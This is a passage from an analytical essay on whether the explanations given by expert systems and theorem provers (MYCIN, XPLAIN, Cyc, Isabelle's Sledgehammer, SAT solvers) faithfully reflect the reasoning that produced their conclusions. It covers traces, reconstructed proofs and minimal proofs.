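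A rule's condition and conclusion are enough for an ordinary case, but the missing steps between them matter when the case is unusual. As Clancey points out, tetracycline won't kill a young patient, but the infection might, and a doctor who knows that the only objection to the drug is discoloured teeth can decide to break the rule against prescribing it. MYCIN cannot make that decision, and its trace doesn't help the doctor make it.

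Clancey divided what was missing into three kinds of knowledge, which he illustrated with Rule 543.

- Strategic knowledge is the plan that determines which goals and hypotheses to pursue first. Here it is the advice to look early for factors that widen the range of possible causes, such as weakened immunity.
- Structural knowledge consists of the categories that connect such a plan to the medical rules. It includes a classification of infections and a division of the causes of bacterial meningitis into common and unusual ones.
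- Support knowledge is the justification for the rule itself. Steroids impair the immune response, which leaves the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

Support knowledge has no natural stopping point. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey thinks that most readers are satisfied much earlier, once the explanation reaches an idea they already know, such as that people don't want black teeth. Such an explanation can satisfy readers even if it is false. Medical students used the idea that bacteria "eat glucose" to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited that explanation, but it still works as a memory aid.

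### Two attempts at repair

Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN's medical knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN, with the strategy written separately from the medicine. Its strategic rules are general, such as the rule to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up "unusual causes" in its classification, finds three groups of bacteria, and investigates each in turn. A low white cell count would be relevant to the first group, but NEOMYCIN begins with the broader question of whether the patient is a compromised host, as a doctor would.

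Because these rules control the questioning, NEOMYCIN can cite them in its explanations. In Southwick's example, a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and NEOMYCIN replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history. This answer is faithful to how NEOMYCIN works, but it would have been false for MYCIN, which had no such plan to consult. Clancey acknowledges, however, that the order of some strategic rules is still arbitrary and that NEOMYCIN, like the other systems he surveyed, contains no support knowledge.

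Swartout addressed the problem by recording the reasoning that goes into writing a program. His system, XPLAIN, rebuilt large parts of a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The older program could describe its steps but not give the reasons for them. If a doctor asked why it needed a patient's calcium level, its explanation was that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium.

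In XPLAIN, an automatic programmer writes the advisory program from two bodies of knowledge. One is a set of causal facts about the heart. The other is a set of general methods, such as a method for anticipating a drug's toxic effects:

1. Search the causal facts for any finding that can cause a dangerous condition that an excess of the drug can also cause.
2. For each such finding, write a step that reduces the dose if the patient has it and otherwise leaves the dose alone.

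Too much digitalis makes parts of the heart other than its natural pacemaker more likely to set the rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous arrhythmia. High calcium and low potassium have the same effect. XPLAIN's search therefore finds both, and XPLAIN writes a step for each. It also records which facts and methods led to which steps. When a doctor asks why the program needs the potassium level, XPLAIN uses this record to explain that low potassium and digitalis can both lead to fibrillation, so the program lowers the dose if potassium is low.

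Writing out the reasons also exposed a mistake. The old program treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis, and multiplied the dose by 0.67 when a patient had it. Before XPLAIN combines several reductions, it checks that the effects of the conditions are additive, and myxedema failed this check. Swartout then found in the medical literature that the disease slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so it belonged in a different part of the calculation. The old program's trace had reported the reduction accurately, which shows that a faithful trace can reveal little about whether a rule is medically correct.

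XPLAIN cannot explain the check that caught the mistake, though Swartout concedes that whether two effects add together is a medical question that a doctor might ask about. It also cannot justify its causal facts, which people enter by hand. By design, its explanations to doctors leave out steps that its builders labeled as bookkeeping.

### Does a faithful trace need the rule's rationale?

A defender of traces can reply that the reason for a rule is a fact about the person who wrote it. MYCIN contained nothing about how steroids affect immunity. It would have given the same advice about J. Smith even if someone had made up Rule 543 for no reason. An explanation that added the missing biology would describe reasoning that never took place in the program, so it would be less faithful than the rule alone.

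Clancey's own evidence supports this reply. When he asked doctors to justify rules they believed and followed, they very often couldn't, or they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. In those cases the rationale was not part of the rule author's thinking or the program's reasoning.

The defender is right about support knowledge, and the tetracycline rule is not a counterexample to the premise that the trace records everything the engine used. But this defence does not cover strategy, because the numbering of the rules, the order of their clauses and the special treatment of Rule 086 are part of the program and affect what it does. Screening clauses raise a different problem. The trace includes them, but a reader cannot tell what they are for without knowing the author's purpose. An author's reasons can therefore affect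 whether people understand a trace correctly, even when those reasons play no part in the run.

XPLAIN complicates the reply because it writes the advisory program itself and records its reasons. But the advisory program does not use the causal facts when it works out a patient's dose. XPLAIN's answer about fibrillation explains why the program checks potassium. To explain why a particular patient's dose came out lower, XPLAIN uses a log of the run. The first answer can be faithful to how the program was written, and the second to how it ran. Neither is a new argument composed after the conclusion is known, unlike Wick and Thompson's later "reconstructive" explanations.

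Ten years after the original article, Clancey had moved towards the defender's view. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) still thought his three-part division was sound, but he no longer saw support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a "design rationale", meant to record what was wrong with the previous version of the model in light of how people had used it. He wrote that any number of rationalizations for or against a rule are possible, depending on the circumstances. He also regretted labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", since they were the team's representations of what three doctors knew. A rationale supplied years after a rule was written is a post hoc explanation of the rule, although Clancey does not use that term, and it may have nothing to do with why the author wrote the rule.

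Users, however, seem to value justifications most. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated expert system in a laboratory. The system offered three types of explanation, closely matching Clancey's distinctions: a trace of the reasoning, a justification, and an account of the strategy. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes towards the system most.

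The experiment used only twenty people and a simulated system, which limits how far its result can be generalized, and it measured how plausible the explanations were, not how faithful. It still suggests that designers face a trade-off between the two. In a system like MYCIN, a justification is the type of explanation least connected to the computation, because the program runs identically without it. Ye and Johnson expect their result to hold in other fields where decisions rest on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in those fields are also least able to notice that a convincing justification played no part in producing the advice.

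## What Cyc's specialised reasoning modules leave out of its justifications

MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that its interpreter ran. Cyc's developers write knowledge in a form people can read, but the program reasons with other forms built for speed. A trace in the readable form therefore has to account for work done in the faster ones, which makes Cyc a harder test of the premise that a trace records everything the engine used.

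### Two levels of knowledge

Cycorp's *Glossary* distinguishes an epistemological level, where Cyc expresses knowledge to users and other programs, from a heuristic level, where it stores knowledge and reasons with it. Statements at the epistemological level are written in CycL, a language much like symbolic logic. The heuristic level is closer to ordinary programming, and Cycorp's *Heuristic level* also calls it the "implementation level".

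Cyc's canonicalizer translates CycL into heuristic-level expressions, and a companion program translates them back. Cycorp compares this to compiling and decompiling code. Two CycL sentences with different wording but the same logical content become the same heuristic-level sentence. Translating back therefore gives a logically equivalent sentence, but the translation alone can't recover the wording an author typed.

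Cyc needs two levels because CycL is too expressive to reason with quickly. Lenat and Marcus write that the team fell into a "trap" by assuming that Cyc would have only one representation of its knowledge. This committed them to looking for a fast, general way to reason in that representation, which probably doesn't exist. The team instead stored the same knowledge in many forms and wrote specialised programs, called heuristic-level modules, to work on them. One module solves *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, another applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. Cyc had 20 modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

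When Cyc answers an application's questions correctly but too slowly, its team shows the chain of reasoning to human experts and asks how they avoid such cumbersome steps. The experts' shortcut often becomes a new module, as happened with chemical equations. Once the module is in place, the long chain still supports the answer, but it no longer describes how Cyc reaches it.

### The theorem prover that Cyc no longer calls

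A general theorem prover can in principle work on any set of CycL statements, and for many years Cyc had one as a last resort. Siegel, Goolsbey and colleagues (2004) listed "general, resolution-based theorem proving" alongside hundreds of specialised modules in *The Cyc System*. Resolution combines two statements at a time, typically after assuming the opposite of the statement to be proved.

In a footnote to Lenat and Marcus, Lenat disclosed that the team had "quietly" switched the prover off about a decade earlier, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. It had been timing out like this for decades. According to Lenat, the only effect of switching it off was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

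Lenat and Marcus offer their example of the smiling parent as a simple illustration of machine deduction, but the disclosure changes how one should read it. Its proof by contradiction is the kind a resolution prover produces, and by their own account Cyc's general resolution prover had not run for about ten years.

Cyc can still apply a rule such as "people love their children" through transformation, which replaces a goal with the rule's conditions, much as the museum's engine does. It could therefore reach the same answer from the same premises by different steps. An explanation listing only the premises would fit either method, but one describing a proof by contradiction would probably misdescribe how Cyc now runs.

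### Is Austin in the Milky Way?

Lenat and Marcus use this question to show how a module saves time. Location is transitive, so if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. A theorem prover might have to follow dozens of links to answer such a question, but five are enough to show the difference.

1. People tell Cyc that Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States, the United States is on Earth, Earth is in the Solar System, and the Solar System is in the Milky Way.
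2. Before anyone asks a question, the module works out the transitive closure of these facts, which contains every pair of places that one or more links connect. Six places in a chain give 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 pairs. Five are the original facts and ten are new.
3. A user asks whether Austin is in the Milky Way. The module looks for that pair in the closure, finds it and answers yes.
4. The user asks why. A readable explanation has to go from Austin to Texas and on through the other three places to the Milky Way.

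The lookup in step 3 used one stored pair and the module's own code, not the five facts. If the trace lists the five facts, it omits what the engine used, so the first premise is false. The second premise, that the recorded steps produced the conclusion, is also false of the lookup.

The module derived the stored pair from the five facts, so they are still part of the answer's history. The closure is like the museum's table of sixteen answers would be if the old engine had filled it in. But the module may not have derived the pair in the order the explanation gives. It could have joined "Austin is on Earth" to "Earth is in the Milky Way" after working out both. The knowledge base might also contain a second route, through Travis County or North America. A plain closure records only that two places are connected, so the route shown in the explanation would have played no special part in the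 answer.

A strictly faithful account of step 3 would be that the module found the pair in its table. This would help a programmer, but the user would learn almost nothing from it about why Austin is in the Milky Way.

Cyc can answer some questions of this kind without a lookup. Cycorp's 2021 overview gives the example that dogs are at least partly tangible. A dozen links connect dogs to partly tangible things, by way of canines, mammals and animals. A computer can follow these links quickly, or answer in one step if someone has stored the closure of the links.

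In a message to a mailing list, Reed (2002), of Cycorp, said that the part of Cyc that handles such hierarchies is a graph. He suggested that Cyc might explain that a dog has fur by saying that dogs are a subclass of mammals and mammals have fur. That explanation is faithful if the module followed the link from dogs to mammals. If the module found the answer in a stored closure, the same explanation is a reconstruction, and a user can't tell from reading it which happened.

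### What a Cyc justification contains

Each support in a Cyc justification is either an assertion (a statement in the knowledge base) or a heuristic-level (HL) support. Cycorp's *HL support* describes the latter as a package for justifications that are "either impractical or impossible to manifest" (write out). A single package can stand for thousands or even millions of justifications.

The number could grow so large because the choices at each step multiply. A chain of twenty steps with two ways to take each step has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, routes from one end to the other. One route is enough to support the answer, but the others matter when someone deletes a fact, because the conclusion should survive if another route remains. Cyc's truth maintenance system withdraws conclusions that have lost their premises, and Cycorp designed one kind of heuristic-level support partly to make this system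 faster.

Some heuristic-level supports can always be reduced to a justification made up only of assertions. The Milky Way answer could have such a support, since the five location facts are all in the knowledge base. Other supports stand for reasoning that Cycorp's programmers wrote as code. Cyc uses code for calculations that would be less efficient in CycL, such as finding the number that comes after another or sorting a collection. These supports may have no chain of assertions for a user to inspect.

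Suppose the museum ran on Cyc and used Cyc's calendar routine to work out Ana's age. The justification could include a heuristic-level support for the result. This would be better than a trace that omitted the routine, because the clerk could see that Cyc had relied on something besides the listed facts and rules. But it would not show whether the routine handled leap years correctly.

The first premise therefore holds for Cyc only in a weak sense. A Cyc justification can have an entry for everything the conclusion rests on, but some entries only mark where reasoning took place, without showing its steps. The "complete, auditable" trace that Lenat and Marcus promise covers the source of every fact and rule Cyc used in an argument. A trace could do that without revealing how Cyc's modules work, since a module's code is neither a fact nor a rule. Cycorp goes further and includes "inference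 methods" among the things its justification chains show, but the name of a method does not show the steps it took.

### What the inference browser adds

Cyc can also keep a much fuller record than its justifications. Cycorp's *Inference* describes a data structure that organises all the information the engine uses to process a query and "all the decisions it makes". Expert users can examine this structure in the inference browser if they ran the query in browsable mode.

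Cycorp's *Inference browser* describes a tool that shows which rules and facts Cyc used, which transformations it made, which contexts it could draw on and how long each step took. The tool also shows aspects of the underlying code that affected the run. This record is available even when the query failed, unlike a justification, which needs an answer to support. However, the record takes "a great deal of practice" to understand. End users instead get an English version with a few key steps, which they can expand for more detail.

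Much of what the browser adds concerns the inference harness, the part of the engine that breaks a query into smaller problems and decides how to work on them. Taylor, Matuszek and colleagues (2007) describe the harness's three components in *Guiding Inference with Policy Search Reinforcement Learning*, which reports an attempt to train one of them. They use "tactic" for a single unit of work, such as splitting a question into two parts, looking up whether a statement is true, or finding the values that make it true.

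| Component | What it does | What appears in a Cyc justification |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Chooses a Tactician for the query, monitors time and memory, and stops work that exceeds the limits | Nothing about the choice or the limits |
| Tactician | Chooses which available tactic to try next | Nothing about the order or the alternatives |
| Worker | Identifies possible tactics, carries out the chosen ones and assembles proofs | The supports for the finished proof |

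The last column follows from Cycorp's definitions. Every item in a Cyc justification is an assertion or a heuristic-level support, so the justification cannot include a decision to try one tactic before another.

Suppose a user asks which cities in the Milky Way have more than a million people. Cyc could list everything in the Milky Way and then look for large cities, or it could list the large cities and check where each one is. The standard Tactician would probably start with the cities, because it scores tactics partly by their estimated number of answers and usually favours those with fewer to keep the search small. Each answer would have the same supports either way, even though the search that starts with cities would finish quickly and the one that starts with everything in the Milky Way might never finish.

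The harness also abandons whole branches of a search when it predicts they will be unproductive. It can try what Cyc's programmers call "Magic Wand" tactics, which almost always fail but take so little time that they are worth attempting. A justification for a successful answer would omit both the abandoned branches and the failed attempts.

Taylor and colleagues tested queries that sometimes needed tens of thousands of inference steps, while Lenat and Marcus describe Cyc's finished arguments as often about a hundred steps long. These figures may not count the same kind of step, but they suggest that most of a difficult search is left out of the explanation. Cycorp estimates that Cyc spends 90% of its time using modules on the problem itself, 9% considering whether to change tactics (for example, by trying to disprove a statement instead of proving it) and 1% considering a different overall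 strategy.

Most of these decisions affect only how quickly Cyc finds an answer, but resource limits can also affect whether it finds one. Cyc sets a budget to suit the application, such as the time a person will wait during a conversation. Its modules estimate how long they will take, and Cyc interrupts any that exceed their estimate and doesn't call those it expects to be too slow. Taylor and colleagues, who allowed 150 seconds per query in their tests, describe Cyc's inference as sound but, because of such limits, not always complete. A user setting also determines whether Cyc may use transformations. Without them, Cyc may fail to answer a question that depends on applying a rule in its knowledge base, even if the answer follows from its contents.

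If a time limit stops Cyc from reaching an answer, a user may notice because the answer is missing. Siegel and colleagues explain that Cyc saves its intermediate results, so a user who allows more time can have it resume without repeating steps. A time limit that affected an answer Cyc did give is harder to notice. Cyc weighs arguments for and against a conclusion, so it could keep a conclusion because the search stopped before it found an opposing argument. The supports would look the same as if Cyc had searched thoroughly and found no objection.

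### Deriving a module's answer again

A defender of Cyc's traces can reply that a module is only a shortcut. If the assertions already entail the conclusion, anyone who doubts the module can rederive its answer from them. Cyc's design supports this reply because it keeps a readable CycL version of each assertion, however many faster versions the modules use. How easy it is to rederive an answer depends on the module.

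A program can easily derive the Milky Way answer again by following the links to find a chain, and a reader can check the five facts. With equations, testing the answer is simpler than deriving it and doesn't require repeating the module's method. If a module gives 2 and 3 as the solutions of x² − 5x + 6 = 0, the reader can substitute each number and confirm that the result is zero. A chemist can check a balanced equation by counting the atoms on each side.

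Other reasoning in code is harder to check. Running the same code again would repeat any mistake in it, so an independent check requires a programmer to read the code or write a second program. Cyc also looks up things like share prices in external databases as it needs them, because copies in its knowledge base would soon be out of date. The price may have changed by the time someone repeats the derivation, so a correct answer could fail the check unless Cyc kept the original value.

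The general theorem prover might be able to do the checking, since it could work directly on CycL without relying on the modules. Its million failures do not rule it out, because Cyc called on it only as a last resort, for questions that the modules had not been able to answer. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one, because the checker only has to confirm each step. But a module that works by lookup or calculation may not provide a proof, and someone would have to find one before the prover could check it.

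Cycorp says Cyc puts its reasoning into English so that "end users can audit, and therefore trust, the system". The company also saves queries as unit tests of the inference engine, which can catch a faulty module if one of those queries exposes the fault.

Auditing the readable chain tests the conclusion more than the module. Suppose a bug made the location module answer yes to every question. A user who asked whether Austin is in the Milky Way would get the right answer, and the five location facts would confirm it. Someone would discover the bug only by asking about a false location, such as whether Austin is in the Andromeda galaxy, and finding no chain of facts to support the answer.

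## Proofs built or rewritten after the answer is known

Cyc's location module looks up its answer in a stored table. If it then shows a chain of facts from Austin to the Milky Way, the lookup did not produce that chain. Such proofs test premise 2, that the recorded steps produced the conclusion.

Chalupsky and Russ (2002), in *WhyNot*, describe three ways to produce a proof for display. The engine can record the proof while answering the query, it can run the query again in an "explanation mode", or a program can generate a proof independently of how the engine reached the answer. Which method a system uses depends on its logic and on the shortcuts that make its engine fast. In a fourth method, the engine records its steps and another program trims or rewrites the record before anyone reads it.

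### Recording the run or repeating it

MYCIN recorded its tree of goals as it worked, and many theorem provers record their steps too. *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic* (2026) describes a way to check such records. These provers generally assume the negation of the statement to be proved and derive formulas until they reach a contradiction. The method keeps the negation as an assumption and turns each of the prover's steps into a small lemma with its own checked proof. A reader can match the lemmas to the prover's output one by one, so premise 2 is well supported in this case.

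Recording every step takes time and memory, so a designer may prefer to repeat a query only when someone asks for an explanation. The second run will show what happened in the first only if the engine makes the same choices again. It will not if someone has swapped the museum's two discount rules in the meantime, and it may not even if the rules are unchanged. PowerLoom, the system Chalupsky and Russ worked on, stores goals it has already proved, so a second run may reuse results that the first run had to prove. Bartl, Blanchette and Nipkow (2025), in *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL*, warn that their experiments with theorem provers are not entirely reproducible, because the provers work under time limits and some do not behave identically every time.

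### Proofs made only for explanation

A description logic is a formal language for defining categories, and its reasoner works out which categories fall under which others. In the 1990s, Deborah McGuinness and Alexander Borgida worked on explaining the answers of one such reasoner, CLASSIC, which rewrites two definitions in a standard form and compares them part by part. Suppose the museum defines a junior member as a student who is a resident and under 25. To determine whether every junior member is a resident, a reasoner of this kind expands the definition into its three parts and checks that "resident" is among them.

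According to *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (Alrabbaa, Baader and colleagues, 2020), McGuinness's 1996 thesis translated the results of this comparison into formal proofs and pruned the unimportant parts. Chalupsky and Russ cite the thesis as a case of proofs made solely for explanation. The proof about junior members might use the rule that anything with several properties has each of them. The comparison is consistent with that rule but never applies it as a separate step. The proof can still match the comparison closely, since each part of the definition appears in both, but the reasoner had its answer before the proof existed.

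### The parent who smiles

Lenat and Marcus's example of the parent watching a daughter's first step shows how much a rewritten proof can differ from the original. Besides the situation and the assumption that the parent is not smiling, the engine has six rules:

1. people love their children;
2. learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy;
3. people smile when something makes them happy;
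4. a first step is a significant accomplishment;
5. people who see an event know who did what;
6. a daughter is one of a person's children.

Lenat and Marcus give only the first two results, that people love their daughters and that this parent loves this daughter, and say that about half a dozen more steps lead to a contradiction. The left column below completes their argument in the same direction. The right column shows another proof by contradiction, which starts from the assumption and works back towards the situation. Some rows combine several steps.

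| Starting from the situation | Starting from the assumption |
|---|---|
| People love their daughters | Nothing about the event makes the parent happy |
| The parent loves this daughter | The parent has not learned of a significant accomplishment by a loved one |
| The parent knows that she has taken her first step, which is a significant accomplishment | The parent does not love this girl |
| This makes the parent happy | She is not the parent's child |
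| The parent smiles | She is not the parent's daughter |
| This contradicts the assumption | This contradicts the situation |

Lenat and Marcus offer a direct explanation that starts from daughters being children and works towards the smile. If the engine followed the left column, this explanation is the engine's record with the assumption and the contradiction removed. Little is lost by removing the assumption, because it is not used until the last line.

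If the engine followed the right column, the record contains almost none of the direct story. The engine concluded that the parent does not love the daughter, as a step toward a contradiction, and never concluded that the parent does. The direct story reverses every step. For example, it uses the rule about happiness and smiling to get from happiness to a smile, while the engine used it to get from no smile to no happiness.

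Researchers have converted refutations into direct proofs. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022) studies variants of a puzzle by the logician George Boolos. In one part of a proof found by the theorem prover E, the prover assumes the opposite of the conclusion and shows that one set after another lacks a certain property. The rewritten version takes the sets in reverse order and shows that each has the property. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a program that turns refutations by another prover, Vampire, into direct proofs, because the paper's method for combining the work of several provers requires direct proofs.

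One could measure the difference with a standard from *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), which requires every statement asserted in one of Euclid's proofs to appear as a step in the formal version. The direct story about the parent would fail this test when compared with the right-hand column. But it uses the same rules and facts, so a reader looking for a false premise will look in the right places. The reversal matters mainly to a programmer who wants to know why the engine took so long or followed a particular path.

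### Sledgehammer finds a proof and Metis finds another

Isabelle is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical proofs and a small kernel checks every inference. Its Sledgehammer tool asks outside theorem provers for help. Bartl and colleagues describe what happens when a user calls it:

1. A filter selects facts from Isabelle's library that look relevant to the goal, typically hundreds of them.
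2. Sledgehammer translates the facts and the goal into the outside provers' language, and the provers search for a proof.
3. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer calls it again with subsets of the facts in its proof, to see whether fewer will do.
4. Sledgehammer gives the remaining facts to provers inside Isabelle, often one called Metis, which search for a proof of their own.

In one Sledgehammer example, the filter selects 512 facts and the prover E finds a proof that uses three of them. Sledgehammer reduces the three to two, and Metis proves the goal from those two in 23 milliseconds. The user sees one line that names Metis and the two facts. Sledgehammer has discarded the structure of E's proof and one of the premises E used. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) points out that the finished text doesn't mention Sledgehammer either.

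*From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) explains that the outside provers' printed proofs were hard to interpret and often ambiguous, so Sledgehammer extracted only the list of axioms. Rebuilding the proof inside Isabelle also means nobody has to trust the outside prover or the translation.

Sometimes a third program supplies the proof the user sees. Bartl and colleagues give the example of proving that x ≤ xⁱ for natural numbers when i is greater than 0. The outside prover veriT finds a proof that includes five facts, and Metis can prove the goal from them. Their new tool then works out which values Metis substituted for the variables in each fact. With those values filled in, the *auto* method proves the goal from only two of the facts, though it fails when given the facts in their general form. Bartl and colleagues prefer the *auto* proof because it leaves out trivial facts and helps the user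 see why the goal holds. Although it explains the mathematics better than veriT's proof does, it is a worse account of how veriT proved the goal.

Whether premise 2 fails here depends on whether the proof is meant to explain E's conclusion or Isabelle's. The line about Metis is an unfaithful account of how E found its answer. But E's proof is not enough for Isabelle, which accepts a goal as a theorem only after its kernel has checked a proof, and Metis supplied that proof. Isabelle therefore accepted the result because of the Metis proof, even though it was built after E had the answer.

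Bartl and colleagues ran Sledgehammer on 5,000 goals, and in one run the outside provers found 3,373 proofs. Isabelle rebuilt 3,128 of them (92.7%) as plain one-line proofs, 44 more as one-line proofs after a new tool filled in values, and 37 as longer, detailed proofs. The other 164 attempts failed, which means an outside prover had reached a conclusion that Isabelle did not accept. Sledgehammer usually tries more methods than this experiment allowed, so everyday users should see fewer failures.

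### Trimming a SAT solver's log

A SAT solver looks for a way to make every clause in a formula true, where a clause is a list of alternatives such as "x or not y". If none exists, the solver can output a log of the clauses it derived, ending in a contradiction. According to *Even shorter proofs without new variables* (2023), solvers mostly log every clause they learn, because it isn't yet clear which ones will be useful. A checker then works backwards from the contradiction, marking the clauses needed to derive it, then those needed for each marked clause, and skipping the rest. The marked clauses make up the trimmed proof.

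This sounds like the safest kind of editing, since it only takes things away. But the log has a gap that the checker has to fill. Heule (2019), in *Trimming Graphs Using Clausal Proof Optimization*, gives a formula with seven clauses:

| Clause | Content |
|---|---|
| C1 | not y, or z |
| C2 | x or z |
| C3 | not x, or y |
| C4 | not x, or not y |
| C5 | x, or not y |
| C6 | y, or not z |
| C7 | x, or not z |

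The log's three lines are "not y", "z" and the contradiction. The contradiction follows from the first two lines and C6. "Not y" follows from C4 and C5, because if y were true, C4 would make x false and C5 would make x true.

The solver can derive z in more than one way. If z is false, C2 makes x true and C3 makes y true. This contradicts C1, which makes y false, and it also contradicts C4, which rules out x and y both being true. A derivation that uses C4 doesn't need C1. The log is the same in both cases because it lists the clauses the solver learned but not how it learned them.

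Heule notes that a log of this kind typically has many justifications, and that the checker's working order affects which clauses it marks. If the solver derived z from C2, C3 and C4, and the checker explains it with C1, C2 and C3, the trimmed proof will include C1, which the solver never used for z. The trimmed proof therefore shows how the checker justified each clause, which may not be how the solver derived it. In *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016), too, a modified checker works out which clauses matter and in what order to apply them, although a solver could in principle record this itself.

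Some programs then solve the problem again. In *Revisiting DRUP-based Interpolants with CaDiCaL 2.0* (2025), a second solver receives only the original clauses that the checker marked, and later calculations use the second solver's proof. Heule's program repeatedly shuffles the clauses of a proof, has the checker justify them again and removes whatever is no longer needed. It also solves the trimmed formula again and can bring back clauses it removed earlier.

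Heule wanted to find a small set of points in the plane that needs at least five colours if points exactly one unit apart must have different colours. The smallest set known before then had 553 points, and he found one with 529 after roughly 100,000 hours of processor time. Nobody using that result needs to know how the first solver run went, and for this purpose the proof is meant to differ from that run.

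### The shortest proof

Alrabbaa and colleagues also look for small proofs, but their aim is to make a reasoner's conclusions easier to understand. They measure a proof's size by counting its sentences, including premises and intermediate conclusions. To find the smallest proof, they search a network of all the inference steps available for the conclusion.

Finding the smallest proof can be hard. Deciding whether there is a proof with at most *n* sentences is NP-complete even when the network is of moderate size, so no known method is fast in every case. If the network can be exponentially larger than the original problem, the task can become NExpTime-complete, a much harder class. The difficulty arises because two parts of a proof can use the same intermediate result, so the best choice for one part depends on the choice made for the other.

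Finding the smallest proof is easier for proofs in the shape of a tree, which derive an intermediate result again each time they need it, because the size of each branch doesn't depend on the others. For networks of moderate size, a method similar to Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route on a map finds the smallest tree quickly. Alrabbaa and colleagues looked for both the smallest tree and the smallest general proof, which can reuse intermediate results, for 1,573 conclusions from real ontologies (collections of definitions in a description logic). The smallest tree was always the smallest general proof with the shared steps repeated wherever they were used, so both searches led to the same proof.

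The inference steps in these tests came from ELK, a reasoner that can list every rule application it performed to produce a given sentence. ELK therefore carried out every step in the smallest proof, but it may have already reached the conclusion by a longer route before it took some of those steps. In that case, Premise 2 would be false.

For example, if R2, the museum's rule for young residents, came first in the file, the engine would give Ana her discount because of her residence and age. That proof has four sentences (two facts, the rule and the conclusion), while the student proof has three. A program that always displays the smallest proof would show that Ana gets the discount as a student, which is true but is not how the engine reached its conclusion.

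Alrabbaa and colleagues also built proofs without using a reasoner's inference rules. Their method removes one term at a time from the premises while keeping everything that follows about the remaining terms. Suppose every cellist is a musician, every musician plays an instrument, and anyone who plays something is a performer. If the method removes "instrument" and then "musician", the intermediate result is that every cellist plays something. If it removes "plays" first, the intermediate result is that every musician is a performer. Both routes prove that every cellist is a performer, and the order of removal determines which proof the reader sees.

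Most of these proofs were about as small as ELK's or smaller, but they were not always easier to follow. One version of the method used 362 different kinds of inference step across the whole set, whereas ELK uses a short, fixed list of rules. Alrabbaa and colleagues conclude that size alone is not enough to measure how hard a proof is to understand. The smallest proof may therefore not be the most helpful to the reader, and it may also differ from the one the engine used.

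### Should an explanation follow the reasoning?

Some researchers have argued that explanations should depart from the engine's reasoning. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992), which builds on their earlier *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989), Wick and Thompson wrote that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They argued that a good explanation often has to reorganise the reasoning substantially and add information the system did not use. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem, to be solved after the system had found its answer.

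Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the "line of reasoning" that an expert system follows from the "line of explanation" that a second process constructs. If the reasoning is too complicated for a user, the second process can substitute an approach that is easier to understand. Wick compares this to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from textbooks and general knowledge when someone asks. He suggests that this freedom to depart from the original reasoning may be partly why human explanations are so good.

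The comparison with people is a weak defence of the practice, since a program can keep a log and so has no need to reconstruct its reasoning as experts do because they can't remember theirs. The quality Wick praises may also be plausibility rather than faithfulness. Moore and Paris, by contrast, put fidelity first among their requirements. Researchers also argued about whether explanation is a primary task of an expert system, equal to problem solving. Wick recalls "heated discussion" of that question at workshops in 1988 and 1990, but says most participants at a similar workshop in 1993 supported the idea.

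*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes RIETO, a tool that explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe without looking at any trace of how the plans were made. When a user asks why a plan specifies a certain value, RIETO finds rules about that kind of value, keeps those that apply to the job and agree with the plan, and shows the most specific one. Because it works only from the rules, the job and the finished plan, it would give the same answer if a person had written the plan. In one session, the user asks why a cutting tool has an insert of size 15, and RIETO answers that a square insert of that size suits cuts with a medium chip section.

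Kühn and Birk ask whether this deceives the user. They concede that developers need a trace to check that the planner applies its rules correctly. But they argue that users mostly need to know whether the plan is good, and that an explanation produced independently of the planner can include criticism of the plan. If RIETO finds no rule that supports a value, it reports this and lists the rules that favour something else. They also think the explainer's judgments are likely to be better than the planner's, because it can apply every relevant rule to one detail, while the planner has to ignore some rules to finish at all. They call this assumption reasonable but don't test it.

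Their argument works for wrong answers but not for right answers reached for the wrong reason. Suppose a bug makes the planner choose size 15 for every cut. RIETO can expose the mistake on a job that needs another size. But when 15 happens to be right, RIETO gives the textbook reason, and the user will naturally assume that the planner considers the chip section. The user then has a false belief about what the planner will do next time. Wick and Thompson's own system, REX, is more flexible than RIETO, since Kühn and Birk report that it lets designers choose how closely an explanation follows the trace.

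A rebuilt proof is harmless if the reader only wants to know whether the conclusion follows, or if the system accepts the conclusion because of that proof, as Isabelle does. It misleads readers who use it to infer which facts or rules the system relied on. Suppose the museum promises to stop using residence records but leaves R2 first in its file and displays the smallest proof for each visitor. An auditor who reads the proofs for young residents who are also students will find no mention of residence, although the engine used it for all of them.

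## Minimal sets of premises as explanations

An auditor who wants to know whether residence can qualify visitors for a discount needs more than one proof per visitor. Some tools can list every set of premises that supports a conclusion, with unnecessary premises removed from each set. They don't show the steps of the proof.

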